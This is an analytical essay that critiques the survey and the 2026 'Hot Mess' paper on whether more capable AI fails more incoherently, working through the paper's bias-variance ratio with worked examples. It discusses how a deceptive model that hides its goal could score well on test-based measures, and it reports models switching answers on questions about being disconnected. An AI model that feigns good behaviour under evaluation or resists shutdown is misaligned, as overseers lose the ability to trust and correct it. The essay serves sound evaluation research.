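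The choice of entities may also have produced part of the trend. One commenter argued this about the organisations, which the commenter thought had been chosen for something like fame. Suppose that companies get scores from 1 to 10 for intelligence and for coherence, that every combination is equally common, and that a company becomes famous only if its two scores add up to at least 12. A famous company with 4 for intelligence must then have 8, 9 or 10 for coherence, which averages 9. A famous company with 9 for intelligence can have anything from 3 to 10, which averages 6.5. The more intelligent famous companies are therefore less coherent on average, although the two qualities are unrelated among companies in general.

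Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known models and humans, but for "diverse" institutions. Anyone listing institutions from memory will mostly think of famous ones, so the objection may still apply to them. But fame should then have produced a downward trend among the humans too, and the commenter who looked at them separately found little sign of one. The ants and oak trees also seem unlikely to have been listed for an unusual combination of intelligence and coherence. Selection may have steepened the slope for organisations and models, but it does not explain the whole result well.

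### How the ranks became "error-incoherence"

The survey reappeared in 2026 as one of three results that Hägele and colleagues present to support their claim that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. The other two results are experiments on models. To show the survey in the same terms as the experiments, the researchers reversed the coherence ranks and called the outcome "error-incoherence".

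The label is wrong, because Sohl-Dickstein did not ask anyone about errors or how much an entity's behaviour varies between attempts. For many of the entities, such as an oak tree, it is hard to say what an error would be, because they have no correct answer to give.

The two ideas can also lead to opposite judgments. One example is the man who always plans to wait an extra day for $110 but always accepts $100 when the time comes. If waiting is the target, he misses it in the same way every time, so his error is all bias and his error-incoherence is 0. A rater thinking about self-undermining behaviour would probably rank him near the bottom for coherence.

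Hägele and colleagues may have introduced the mistake while tidying up the paper, when they changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence." Anthropic's summary of the work describes the survey more accurately, as a finding that smarter entities are "subjectively judged to behave less coherently." *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* goes further, calling it "unserious" to report the survey as a separate line of evidence. That is a bit harsh, since the survey was a reasonable motive for the experiments, but it can't confirm their results because it didn't measure the same thing.

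### Improving the survey

Sohl-Dickstein ends his post with a list of ways to strengthen the case, of which the most useful is probably to vary the definition of coherence. A researcher could give one group of raters the phrase about a utility function and another the phrase about self-undermining behaviour. If the trend appeared only in the first group, it would mostly reflect the number of things that clever agents want. If it also appeared in the second, the hypothesis would be better supported, although those raters could still be misunderstanding what they saw.

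He would also replace the sorting of a long list with comparisons of two entities at a time, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. A formula can turn many such answers into Elo scores, which were invented to rank chess players. The gap between two scores indicates what share of raters would choose one entity over the other. This is much less work for each rater, and it lets people compare only the things they know about, which could help with the problem of the crows. If ornithologists rated crows as more coherent than other people did, that would suggest that the other people didn't understand the purpose of what crows do, though ornithologists might also be biased in favor of crows.

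More raters, more entities and a published analysis plan would all make it less likely that the trend is a fluke, but they would not correct a misunderstanding that most raters share. If most people cannot see why a crow flew off, for example, a larger sample of them would still misjudge its behavior.

Some of the critics would also change the intelligence axis. One complains that "intelligence" suggests a mathematics professor in an ivory tower. This critic would rather rank entities by how good they are at getting what they want, since that is what AI companies are trying to improve. The raters were told to ignore effectiveness, so the survey doesn't show whether that ranking would produce the same trend.

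Sohl-Dickstein thinks it would be best to avoid subjective judgements altogether. For intelligence, he suggests using training compute or parameter count for models, IQ for humans, and the encephalisation quotient for other animals, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. He admits that coherence is harder to measure. For models, he proposes measuring how well performance holds up under small changes to the task or the random seed. This is promising because the experimenter can choose changes that plainly should not matter.

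For living things and organisations, Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring incoherence as the share of a limiting resource, such as food, time or money, that goes on activities with no direct link to survival and reproduction or to the organisation's mission. But this assumes that we know the agent's aims. A woman who has no children and spends her evenings playing the piano would score poorly, even if she cares most about music. He points out that it is unclear how to count play, sexual display or an organisation's fundraising. These choices could decide the result. If cleverer animals play more, a researcher who counts play as waste will find them less coherent, but one who counts it as learning will not. Sohl-Dickstein hopes that the effect will be large enough for such choices not to matter much, and says that researchers should test whether they do.

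### Giving raters the agent's information

None of these changes directly tests whether raters mistake good reasons for disorder. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge the same behaviour with and without the information the agent had.

AI agents would be the easiest place to start, because the researchers can record everything an agent reads and can arrange the cause of a change in advance. They might use three episodes with the coding agent that is trying to correct a shop's checkout totals:

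1. The agent reads a log showing that the exchange rate is out of date, and switches from the tax function to the currency code.
2. The agent makes the same switch without having read anything new, and when the researchers restart it from the same point, it usually stays with the tax function.
3. The agent reads the log but keeps repairing the tax function.

Every rater would know the task. One group would see only the edits, and another would also see what the agent had read before each edit. The groups need different people because someone who has seen what the agent read can't judge the edits as if they hadn't.

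If the informed raters are using the information properly, they should give the first agent a higher score than the uninformed raters do, and the third agent a lower one. The second agent's score should not go up. If the information raises all three scores, the raters are probably being generous to any agent they are given background on. To check for this, a further group could read a log of the same length that is unrelated to the fault.

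The researchers would then repeat the exercise with weaker and stronger models on the same tasks, picking episodes at random to avoid favouring memorable ones. Suppose, for example, that uninformed raters give the weaker model 8 out of 10 for coherence and the stronger one 4, while informed raters give them 8 and 7. The gap between the models would shrink from four points to one, so three of the four points were due to what the uninformed raters did not know. Other comparisons would test the other explanations.

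| Explanation of the trend | What the researchers would do | What they should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Raters lack the agent's information | Show the same episodes with and without it | The gap between weaker and stronger agents shrinks when raters have the information |
| Raters reward predictable behaviour | Include simple agents that defeat their own purpose, like the circling ant | These agents still get high scores from informed raters |
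| Raters imagine cleverer agents in more situations | Show every agent in the same few situations | The gap is small even without the information |
| Cleverer agents undermine themselves more | Make all of these comparisons | A gap remains in every one |

More than one of these could be true at once, so the size of each effect would matter more than whether it exists.

The design would be harder to apply to the entities in the original survey. Researchers could film a crow and tell some of the raters where its food was, or take an old decision by a company and show some of them the board papers. But they would have to guess what the crow wanted, and the company might have had several aims that its directors disagreed about. Nobody could show a rater everything Congress has ever done, so raters would be judging particular episodes rather than an entity's general character.

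Even with AI agents, informed raters can judge only whether a change of course makes sense given what the agent had read. The agent might have read the log, ignored it, and switched to the currency code by chance. The raters would then credit it with a good reason that had played no part in the switch.

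## How does the error-variance measure define and calculate incoherence?

Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence from a model's outputs, without raters. They apply a formula that statisticians have long used to judge training methods.

The numbers in the worked examples that follow are invented, and the algebra is not taken from the paper, but both use its formulas.

### From many models to many runs

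Suppose a researcher is training a program to estimate house prices. She trains it 100 times, each time on a different sample of past sales, and asks all 100 versions to price a house worth £300,000. The estimates average £280,000, so the bias is £20,000. They also scatter around that average, and the variance is the average squared distance between an estimate and £280,000. Together the two parts make up the average squared error:

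average of (output − target)² = (average output − target)² + average of (output − average output)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The classical formula has a third term for noise in the target. For example, two identical houses may sell for different prices. Hägele and colleagues set this term to zero, which assumes that every question has one right answer and that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will appear to have a large bias.

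In the classical use, the scatter comes from training. If the 100 estimates vary widely, the method depends too much on which sales it was trained on. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model repeatedly, so the scatter comes from differences between its runs. Even a model produced by a very unreliable training method has no variance in this sense if it gives the same answer in every run.

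### The Brier version

Multiple-choice answers are letters, which can't be averaged, so the measure represents each answer as a list with one number per option. If there are two options and the first is right, the target is (1, 0). A run that picks the right option also gives (1, 0), and a run that picks the wrong one gives (0, 1). The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the run's list and the target, so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores 1 + 1 = 2.

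Take a model that picks the right option in 60 per cent of its runs.

- Its error is 2 in 40 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.80.
- Its average output is (0.6, 0.4). Both numbers are 0.4 away from the target, so the squared bias is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.
- The variance is the average squared distance of the runs from (0.6, 0.4). This is 0.32 for a right answer and 0.72 for a wrong one, so the average is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.

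Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, or 0.48/0.80 = 0.60.

If the model then improves and picks the right option in 90 per cent of runs, its error falls to 0.20, its squared bias to 0.02 and its variance to 0.18. Its answers are much more consistent, with less than half the variance they had before, but its error-incoherence rises to 0.90 because the squared bias has fallen by a larger proportion.

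The result is the same for any share of right answers. Call the share p. A wrong answer costs 2 and happens in 1 − p of the runs, and the average output is 1 − p away from the target in both places, so:

error = 2(1 − p)

squared bias = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2(1 − p) − 2(1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = 2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p

With two options and one definite answer per run, then, error-incoherence on a question is simply the share of runs that the model gets right. (If it gets them all right there is no error to divide by, and the ratio has no value.)

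This is an odd thing for a measure of incoherence to equal. In the blog post that accompanies the paper, Hägele and colleagues explain that a score of 0 means that all errors "are systematic and produce identical outcomes", while a score of 1 means that errors are random. But when a question has only two options, all of a model's errors on it are identical, because there is only one wrong answer. The model that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore always fails in the same way, yet it scores 0.90. This is because the formula compares each run with the average of all the runs, including the correct ones, so here it detects that the model fails only sometimes.

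With more than two options, the score also depends on how widely the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model picks the right one of four options in 60 per cent of runs. It scores 0.60 if its wrong answers are all the same and 0.73 if they are spread evenly over the other three options. This sensitivity to scatter brings the score closer to the ordinary idea of inconsistent errors. But a model that guesses at random scores exactly 0.50, however many options there are, while a model that is right in nine runs out of ten scores at least 0.90.

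### Letting the model say how sure it is

Hägele and colleagues asked the leading commercial models to choose one option and also to give the probability that each option was correct. They asked for probabilities to give the models a way to express uncertainty, and they use these answers in their main results.

This can change the score a great deal. A model that answers (0.6, 0.4) in every run has the same average output as the one that picks the right option in 60 per cent of runs, and therefore the same squared bias of 0.32. But its output never changes, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The two models might be equally unsure of the answer, but the second model's uncertainty shows only when the question is repeated.

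### The KL version

The paper's main measure for multiple-choice questions defines the error of a run as its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the minus sign.) A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 has no error, and the error grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

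To split this error, Hägele and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one set of probabilities, Q, is from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = sum over the options of P × log(P/Q)

The decomposition is then:

average error = D(target‖centre) + average of D(centre‖output)

The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. To calculate the centre, which is a kind of average output, the researchers take the geometric mean of each option's probabilities across all the runs, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

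Suppose a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.8 in half its runs and 0.2 in the other half. The geometric mean is 0.4 for both options, and rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a centre of (0.5, 0.5). With natural logarithms, the error is 0.916, of which 0.693 is bias and 0.223 is variance. The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, or 0.24. The Brier version gives 0.26 for the same runs.

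The two versions can also give very different values. When a run gives an option a probability of exactly 0, the logarithm is infinite, so the researchers first add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale. A definite wrong answer then has an error of about 27.6. The next table applies both versions to a model that commits to one of two options in every run.

| Share of runs that are right | Error-incoherence, Brier | Error-incoherence, KL |
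|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The KL figures jump because the geometric mean of such extreme probabilities puts almost all the weight on whichever answer is more common. At 60 per cent, the mean gives the right answer a probability of about 0.996, so hardly any bias is left and nearly all the error counts as variance.

A third version, the 0/1 error, makes this dependence on the most common answer explicit. Its bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and its variance is the share of runs that give any other answer. If 60 per cent of runs are right, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.40, which add up to the error rate of 0.40. If 40 per cent are right and the rest all give the same wrong answer, the bias is 1 and the variance is again 0.40. The error rate is then 0.60, so the variance has to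 be subtracted from the bias, because the runs that differ from the most common answer are the ones that are right. Since variance adds to the error on some questions and reduces it on others, Hägele and colleagues do not calculate error-incoherence for this version.

The researchers report that all three versions give qualitatively similar results. This agreement makes the direction of a trend more credible, but a single figure such as 0.60 means little unless we know which version produced it and whether the model gave letters or probabilities. They note slight differences between the Brier and KL results for the Gemma3 and Llama3 model families, which sometimes failed to give a readable answer. When that happened, the researchers assigned equal probability to every option. With four options, this adds about a third as much error as a definite wrong answer under Brier, but only a twentieth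 as much under KL.

### Code, and questions without a target

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from real software bug reports. Its creators check each solution with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Some tests fail before the repair and should pass afterwards, while others already pass and should continue to.

Hägele and colleagues ran each model 30 times on each of 500 tasks. For every run they wrote a list with a 1 for each test that the code passed and a 0 for each that it failed. The target is a list of 1s. If y is the result of one test in one run, and ȳ is the average result of that test over the 30 runs, the formula for a task is:

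average of (1 − y)² = average of (1 − ȳ)² + average of (y − ȳ)²

The averages are over all the tests and, where the runs differ, over all the runs. Suppose a task has two tests, and the agent's code passes the first in every run and the second in half of them. The error is 0.25, the squared bias and the variance are 0.125 each, and the error-incoherence is 0.50. The code never fails the first test, so that test adds nothing to the error or its two parts. The error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate of the second test, for the same reason that it equals the share of right answers on a question with two options.

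This calculation depends only on what the code achieves, not on how the agent wrote it. Two runs that repair a fault in different ways add nothing to the variance if their code passes the same tests. If a run reaches 250 messages or one hour, the researchers record the tests as though the agent had changed nothing, so all such runs look alike, whatever the agent was doing at the time.

Some of the other experiments used questions about AI safety, such as how a model would feel about being disconnected. When these questions came with answer options, the researchers used the option labelled as safe as the target. When the model wrote freely, there was no target, so they couldn't measure bias. They turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how far the embeddings spread around their average. They reported this variance on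 its own rather than as a ratio.

### Adding up over many questions

To score a model on a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

error-incoherence of the set = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

The score of a set of questions is its total variance divided by its total error, which can differ from the average of the individual questions' scores. Suppose a model gets one question right in 60 per cent of its runs and another in 90 per cent. The variances add up to 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 and the errors to 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, so the set scores 0.66, while the average of 0.60 and 0.90 is 0.75. The first question has four times as much error as the second, so it counts four times as much. In general, when there are two options and definite answers, the set's score is the average share of right answers, with each question weighted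 by its error, so questions the model always gets right have no weight.

Under this weighting, failures to solve a SWE-bench task can count very differently depending on how many of the task's tests already pass. If a task has one failing test to repair and 99 that already pass, an agent that never repairs the fault but breaks nothing has an error of only 0.01. On a task with a single test, the same failure gives an error of 1 and counts a hundred times as much.

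The estimates also depend on the number of runs. Hägele and colleagues know of no unbiased way to estimate their Brier and KL quantities from a limited number of runs, so they asked o3-mini each GPQA question 100 times and drew repeated samples of different sizes from the answers. The estimates settled at about 30 runs, but only when averaged over all the questions. For a single question, 30 runs can easily miss a rare answer. A model that answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time will make no mistakes in about three out of four sets of 30 runs.

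They also had o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance between groups fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the Brier bias did not change. This suggests that variance can be read as the part of the error that averaging many runs would remove.

### Why a ratio?

Better models make fewer errors, so both bias and variance usually fall as models improve. Variance alone would therefore mostly reflect how accurate a model is. Hägele and colleagues want to know what kind of errors remain, so they divide variance by total error, which they argue separates the type of error from its rate. A model with few errors can then have the same score as a model with many.

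The ratio does not achieve this on a single question with two options and definite answers. The error is 2(1 − p) and the error-incoherence is p, so each can be calculated from the other.

Over many questions, the ratio can distinguish a model that occasionally errs on any question from one with a fixed gap in its knowledge, even when both have the same accuracy. For example, two models might each take a test of ten two-option questions and answer correctly in 81 per cent of all runs. The first is right 81 per cent of the time on every question. The second always gets one question wrong and is right 90 per cent of the time on the other nine. The first model scores 0.81 and the second only 0.43, because more than half of the second model's error comes from the question it always misses.

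For the same reason, a model's error-incoherence can fall as the model improves. If the model stops making occasional slips but still misses the question it always missed, its remaining errors will be mostly bias. Higher accuracy therefore does not always raise the ratio, but anyone comparing models of different ability has to check how much of a change in the ratio comes from accuracy alone.

### Objections to the ratio

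The LessWrong user RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, considers the technical definition uninteresting. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever makes a mistake, but nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1. He sees no reason to conclude that such a model could not coherently pursue goals that conflict with his interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent, as he says a rock would.

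Another LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, classifies such complaints as doubts about construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to.

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM's examples in the discussion. He agreed about the broken model, but said that a rock's score is undefined until someone specifies an objective for it and a way to compare its behavior with that objective. A commenter added that the paper is about very capable systems, so silly results for very simple ones don't matter much. This is a fair answer to the rock example. The broken model is a bigger problem because the paper compares small models with large ones, and a small model could score as coherent because it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

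The author replied that high error-incoherence in the nearly perfect model would indeed be good news, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to do so would vary between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a bad goal. In support, the commenter suggested that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would be able to identify which action best served that goal and would usually have no reason to choose at random, so its failures should be consistent.

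RobertM complains that the paper assumes away deceptive models, which would behave well until they had a chance to act on a hidden goal. The author replies that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people do not want. But the formula includes only the errors that occur in the test, so the model would count as biased only if it started to act on its goal during the test. While it was still giving the right answers in order to seem trustworthy, its only errors would be accidental, and it could score close to 1. The range of situations in the test therefore limits what the ratio can show.

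RobertM also objects to the link between bias and wrong goals. In the paper, failures dominated by bias correspond to the consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but he points out that a model may be biased because it lacks an ability, not because it is inclined to do something else. The author replied that he found the distinction confusing and asked whether RobertM meant intention. The distinction seems sound, whatever the right word for it is. The formula would treat a student who always gives the wrong date for a battle by mistake just like one who had decided to fail the exam.

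Hägele and colleagues divide bias differently, into the distance between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the distance between that objective and what its developers wanted. They think the second part was unimportant in their tasks, where the target was clear. But they worry that it would dominate in very capable models with badly chosen objectives, because training would keep reducing the variance and the first part of the bias. Their experiments do not measure the two parts separately, and neither part distinguishes a missing ability from a wrong goal.

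### From "incoherence" to "error-incoherence"

Much of the dispute was about the name "incoherence". A commenter on RobertM's post recalled a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity*, which warned researchers against naming a technical invention after something familiar in human minds and then announcing discoveries about the familiar thing. The commenter thought "incoherence" was another example of this mistake.

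The author who suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name also listed two kinds of coherence that the paper does not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are related. For example, a coding agent might misread the task in a different way at the start of each run, then make a dozen mistakes that all follow from that misreading. Each run would be coherent in the second sense, but the test results could still have high variance across runs.

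The researchers revised the blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and to clarify that it means the share of error due to variance. They also changed some of their conclusions, for example from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent." The paper still uses both terms, formally defining "incoherence" but later referring to "error-incoherence".

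The abstract changed in a similar way. In the version on the ICLR website, Hägele and colleagues write that the longer models spend reasoning and acting, "the more incoherent they become." In the revised paper, they write that "their failures" become more incoherent. The difference is important because, in the example with two options, when the model goes from 60 to 90 per cent right, its error-incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Its failures are then more incoherent in the technical sense, but the model gives the same answer more often.

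The researchers did not correct the end of the abstract, though. In both versions, they predict that as AIs take on harder tasks, their failures will be "accompanied by more incoherent behavior." A rise in the ratio does not by itself support that prediction, because the ratio can rise while a model's behaviour becomes more consistent.

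## What besides random inconsistency raises the variance score?

Some of the variance in error-incoherence comes from random sampling, but runs can also differ in what the model has read. The formula adds up both without distinguishing them.

### Variance within contexts and between them

The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, splits the variance in two. Write Y for the output of a run and C for its context. Then:

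Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

Here E means an average. The first term is the average variance within a context, which is how much runs differ when the model has the same information. The second is the variance of the context averages, which is how much the average output changes from one context to another.

The law of total variance holds because a run's difference from the overall average is its difference from its own context's average plus that average's difference from the overall average. Squaring this sum gives the two squared differences plus twice their product. The product averages to zero because, within each context, the runs' differences from the context's average cancel out.

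Suppose three agents must each decide whether to keep a new version of a shop's software or roll back to the old one. A rollback counts as 1 and keeping the new version counts as 0.

The first agent rolls back in 90 per cent of runs when the log shows that payments are failing, and in 10 per cent when it shows that they are going through. The second rolls back in 90 per cent of runs when the request reads "Should we roll back?" and in 10 per cent when it reads "Is a rollback needed?" The third rolls back in half its runs, whatever the log or the wording. Each log and each wording appears half the time.

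An action that an agent takes with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For the first two agents, the variance within each context is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Their context averages, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between contexts is 0.4² = 0.16.

| What the agent responds to | Variance between contexts | Average variance within contexts | Pooled variance |
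|---|---|---|---|
| The log | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The wording | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The pooled variance alone can't distinguish the three agents. The split identifies the third, whose variation is all noise, but a researcher can separate the first two only by knowing that failing payments are a reason to roll back and a difference in wording is not.

Averaging runs would not distinguish the three agents either. If each run had a newly drawn context, the variance of all three would fall in inverse proportion to the number of runs averaged, as o4-mini's did. Such a fall therefore does not show that the variation was noise.

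Scoring decisions as right or wrong distinguishes the first agent from the other two. Suppose a rollback is right when payments are failing and wrong when they are not, and a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first agent is right 90 per cent of the time with either log, so its variance drops to 0.09, and none of that comes from differences between contexts. If the other two agents are dealing with a version that really is faulty, they should always roll back, and their variance is still 0.25. A target that changes with the evidence therefore keeps good responses to evidence out of the variance.

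Dividing by the error then makes the first agent look worse again. Its error is 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 0.90, while the other two agents score 0.50. This difference comes from the effect of accuracy on the ratio, not from how the agent uses the log.

### What differs between runs in each experiment

How much of this matters for the 2026 results depends on what the researchers changed between runs, which varied by experiment.

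| Task | What the researchers vary | Possible sources of variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | 10 sets of worked examples, with 3 runs for each set | Sampling and the examples |
| GPQA for the Gemma3 and Llama3 models | Nothing, and the prompt has no worked examples | Sampling |
| Safety questions with answer options | Nothing (30 runs of each question) | Sampling |
| Safety questions with free answers | Nothing (30 runs of each question) | Sampling, including the choice of words |
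| SWE-bench | Nothing at the start (30 runs of each task) | Sampling, and what the agent finds as it works |
| Synthetic optimiser | 4,096 starting points | Apparently the starting points alone |

On GPQA and MMLU, the variance is nearly all noise or arbitrary sensitivity, unless different considerations come up in the model's own reasoning. It would therefore be unfair to say that the measure penalizes models for responding to reasons on these benchmarks. The worked examples in a prompt do not affect which answer to a chemistry question is right. If a model answers B after one set of examples and C after another, at least one of those answers is wrong, and the model is being arbitrarily sensitive to the examples. One set might include a similar question, and the model would be right to learn from it, but it would still be making mistakes when it had the other sets.

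The examples can have a large effect. When Gemma3 and Llama3 models were given GPQA examples that showed answers without reasoning, they tended to skip the reasoning too, and they did worse. The researchers therefore removed the examples for these two families but kept them for Qwen3. This was sensible, but it means that Qwen3's variance on GPQA includes the effect of changing the examples, while the variance of the other two families does not. A difference in error-incoherence between Qwen3 and the other two could come partly from this.

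Hägele and colleagues also looked at sampling and the examples separately, by counting the questions on which a model changed its answer at least once. For sampling, they checked whether the answer changed when they ran the same prompt again. For the examples, they took the most common answer from the three runs with each set and checked whether it was the same for all ten sets. They found changes on a large share of questions.

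With only three runs per set, however, chance alone can change the most common answer. Suppose a model ignores the examples and picks A in 80 per cent of its runs and B in the rest. B will be the most common answer in about 10 per cent of sets. Over ten sets, the chance that the most common answer differs between sets is about two in three. The check would therefore usually indicate that the examples had changed the answer, even though they had no effect.

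Formatting is a smaller source of variance on multiple-choice questions, because the researchers counted an unreadable answer as equal probabilities for every option. Suppose a model always picks the right one of four options, but a tenth of its answers are unreadable. Under the Brier version, its error is 0.075 and its variance is 0.0675, so its error-incoherence is 0.90 even though it always picks the same option. This can hardly matter for the leading commercial models, since o3-mini never broke the format, Sonnet 4 did so in at most 0.04 per cent of answers, and o4-mini in at most 1.8 per cent.

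In the safety questions with answer options, almost any variation is noise, because the prompt is identical each time and the answer is a letter. When Sonnet 4 answers one question about being disconnected, it switches between A and B on almost every run. This question is not typical, since the researchers chose it for being among the most variable in the set. But error-incoherence does detect the switching, and a developer would want to know about it. Few developers would be indifferent about whether their model objects to being switched off, the way a person might be indifferent between two equally good apples.

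### An optimiser with no randomness in it

The synthetic optimiser is a small model that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl. The bowl is the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is a position in four dimensions and b is the lowest point. A is a matrix that sets how steeply the bowl rises in each direction, and here the steepest direction curves 50 times as sharply as the shallowest. The program always moves in the direction that goes down fastest, and each of its steps has a length of 0.005.

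The researchers recorded 20,000 of the program's routes, each 4,096 steps long with a random start. They wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The models had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

To test a model, the researchers placed it at 4,096 random starting points and let it take 2,048 steps from each, with every step starting where the model's previous step had ended. They calculated bias and variance from the final positions and the lowest point of the bowl. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to keep up long, coherent sequences of actions.

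But the models chose their digits at temperature zero, always taking the most probable one. A model that starts twice from the same point should therefore follow the same route and stop in the same place, giving no variance. The variance apparently comes from comparing the final positions of routes that began in different places, though some doubt remains because the paper describes the calculation only briefly.

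The target is the same for every starting point, so the model should reach it wherever it begins. A final position that depends on the starting point is an error, but because the error is repeatable, it is not noise and is closer to arbitrary sensitivity.

On this reading, even a perfect copy of the program would have a high error-incoherence. Suppose the bowl has only one dimension and its lowest point is at 0. Starting from 0.102, the program takes 20 steps of 0.005 and reaches 0.002. Its steps cannot get any shorter, so the next one overshoots to −0.003, the one after returns to 0.002, and it keeps alternating between the two. After 2,048 steps it is at 0.002. If it starts from 0.107, it is at −0.003 after the same number of steps. Over many starting points, the final positions lie on both sides of 0 and their average is close to 0, so there is almost no bias and nearly all of the tiny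 remaining error counts as variance.

The paper reports that small models, by contrast, reach a point where they can no longer follow the right route and stop making progress, which reduces their variance. If a small model gets stuck in nearly the same wrong place from many different starts, most of its error is bias.

So error-incoherence could rise with size in this experiment partly because larger models imitate the program better. The size of this effect depends on how many routes get close enough to the lowest point for overshooting to matter. In the one route the paper plots for every model size, the largest model follows the program almost perfectly. The researchers could test this explanation by calculating the program's own error-incoherence from the same 4,096 starts. If it were as high as the largest models', we could infer little from the trend about whether size makes behaviour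 less coherent.

### What an agent finds while it works

On SWE-bench, every run of a task begins with the same bug report and code, but the runs soon diverge because the agent happens to open different files and so gets different information.

The coding agent with the faulty checkout page might open the log in half of its runs. It might then repair the fault in 90 per cent of the runs in which it reads that the exchange rate is out of date, and in 10 per cent of the others. Its variance would be 0.25, of which 0.16 would come from the difference between runs in which it read the log and runs in which it did not. These are the same numbers as for the agent that responded to the log before a rollback, but here the researchers gave the agent the same starting information every time.

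The 0.16 is hard to classify. Chance determined whether the agent opened the log, so in one sense the whole difference is due to chance. But the agent was right to change its repair after reading the log, and the way to improve the agent is to make it open the log every time. Making it less responsive to logs would also reduce the variance, but it would then fail nearly every time.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes a failure in which an agent goes ahead without information it could have obtained with one tool call or clarifying question. The post suggests prompting the agent to ask for more information before it takes a risky step, to see if such failures go away. It also describes an agent that has taken in everything relevant but still acts badly because its values are wrong. Such an agent would usually make the same choice each time, which would count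 as bias. But if two of its principles were almost evenly balanced, small random differences could tip the decision either way, and the failure would count as variance.

These differences matter because high variance may not tell us whether an AI lost track of its aim. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues illustrate an incoherent failure with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Another AI might always try to run the plant safely but check a certain pressure gauge on only half of its shifts. This would be no better for the plant's owners, and the AI's accident record might have the same variance. But this AI would have one aim throughout, and the owners could fix the problem with a checklist.

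The agent's surroundings can also add variance. SWE-bench runs have a one-hour limit, so a slow agent could finish when the model's servers are fast but run out of time when they are slow, even though it is doing the same work.

### Free answers and their wording

Hägele and colleagues measured variance in the open-ended answers to the safety questions as the average squared distance of each question's 30 embeddings from their mean.

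An embedding represents meaning only roughly, so two sentences that say the same thing usually have slightly different embeddings. Suppose a model answers a question about being switched off with "I would accept that decision" in one run and "That would be fine with me" in the next. Its variance is above zero even though it took the same position both times. A model that always used the same stock phrase would score lower without being any more consistent in its views. The score can also be too low, because "I would object" and "I would not object" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings.

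Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that deals with rewording, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question several times and sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, and a language model makes that judgement. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all the answers mean the same and rises as the answers spread over more groups:

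entropy = −sum over the groups of (share of answers × log of that share)

If a model agrees to be switched off in all 30 runs but phrases its answer differently each time, its semantic entropy is 0. If it agrees in 20 runs and refuses in 10, the entropy is 0.64 with natural logarithms. The embedding variance would be above zero in both cases, and nobody could tell from the variance alone how much of it came from the refusals.

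Semantic entropy does not help when several answers with different meanings are equally good. If someone asks a model to name a kitten and it suggests a different name in each of 30 runs, the entropy is at its maximum, about 3.4, although no answer is a mistake. Many of the safety questions are presumably less open than that. But if a model may reasonably raise either of two concerns about a plan, switching between them across runs is weak evidence of incoherence. To exclude such cases, a researcher could decide in advance which answers are acceptable and count only changes between an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one.

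### Randomising on purpose

Sometimes an agent does best by choosing at random. Say a ticket inspector can check one of two train lines each morning, and fare dodgers watch where he goes. If he always checks the northern line, they will all take the southern one, but if he tosses a coin each morning, they can't predict which line he will check.

Suppose a researcher scores the inspector with the Brier version and takes an even split, (0.5, 0.5), as the target. Each morning's choice is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its squared distance from the target is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Over many mornings his average choice matches the target, so the bias is 0, the whole error of 0.5 is variance, and his error-incoherence is 1. A colleague who checks the northern line every day has the same error, but all of it is bias, so his error-incoherence is 0. The colleague scores as perfectly coherent, even though fare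 dodgers can evade him by taking the other line.

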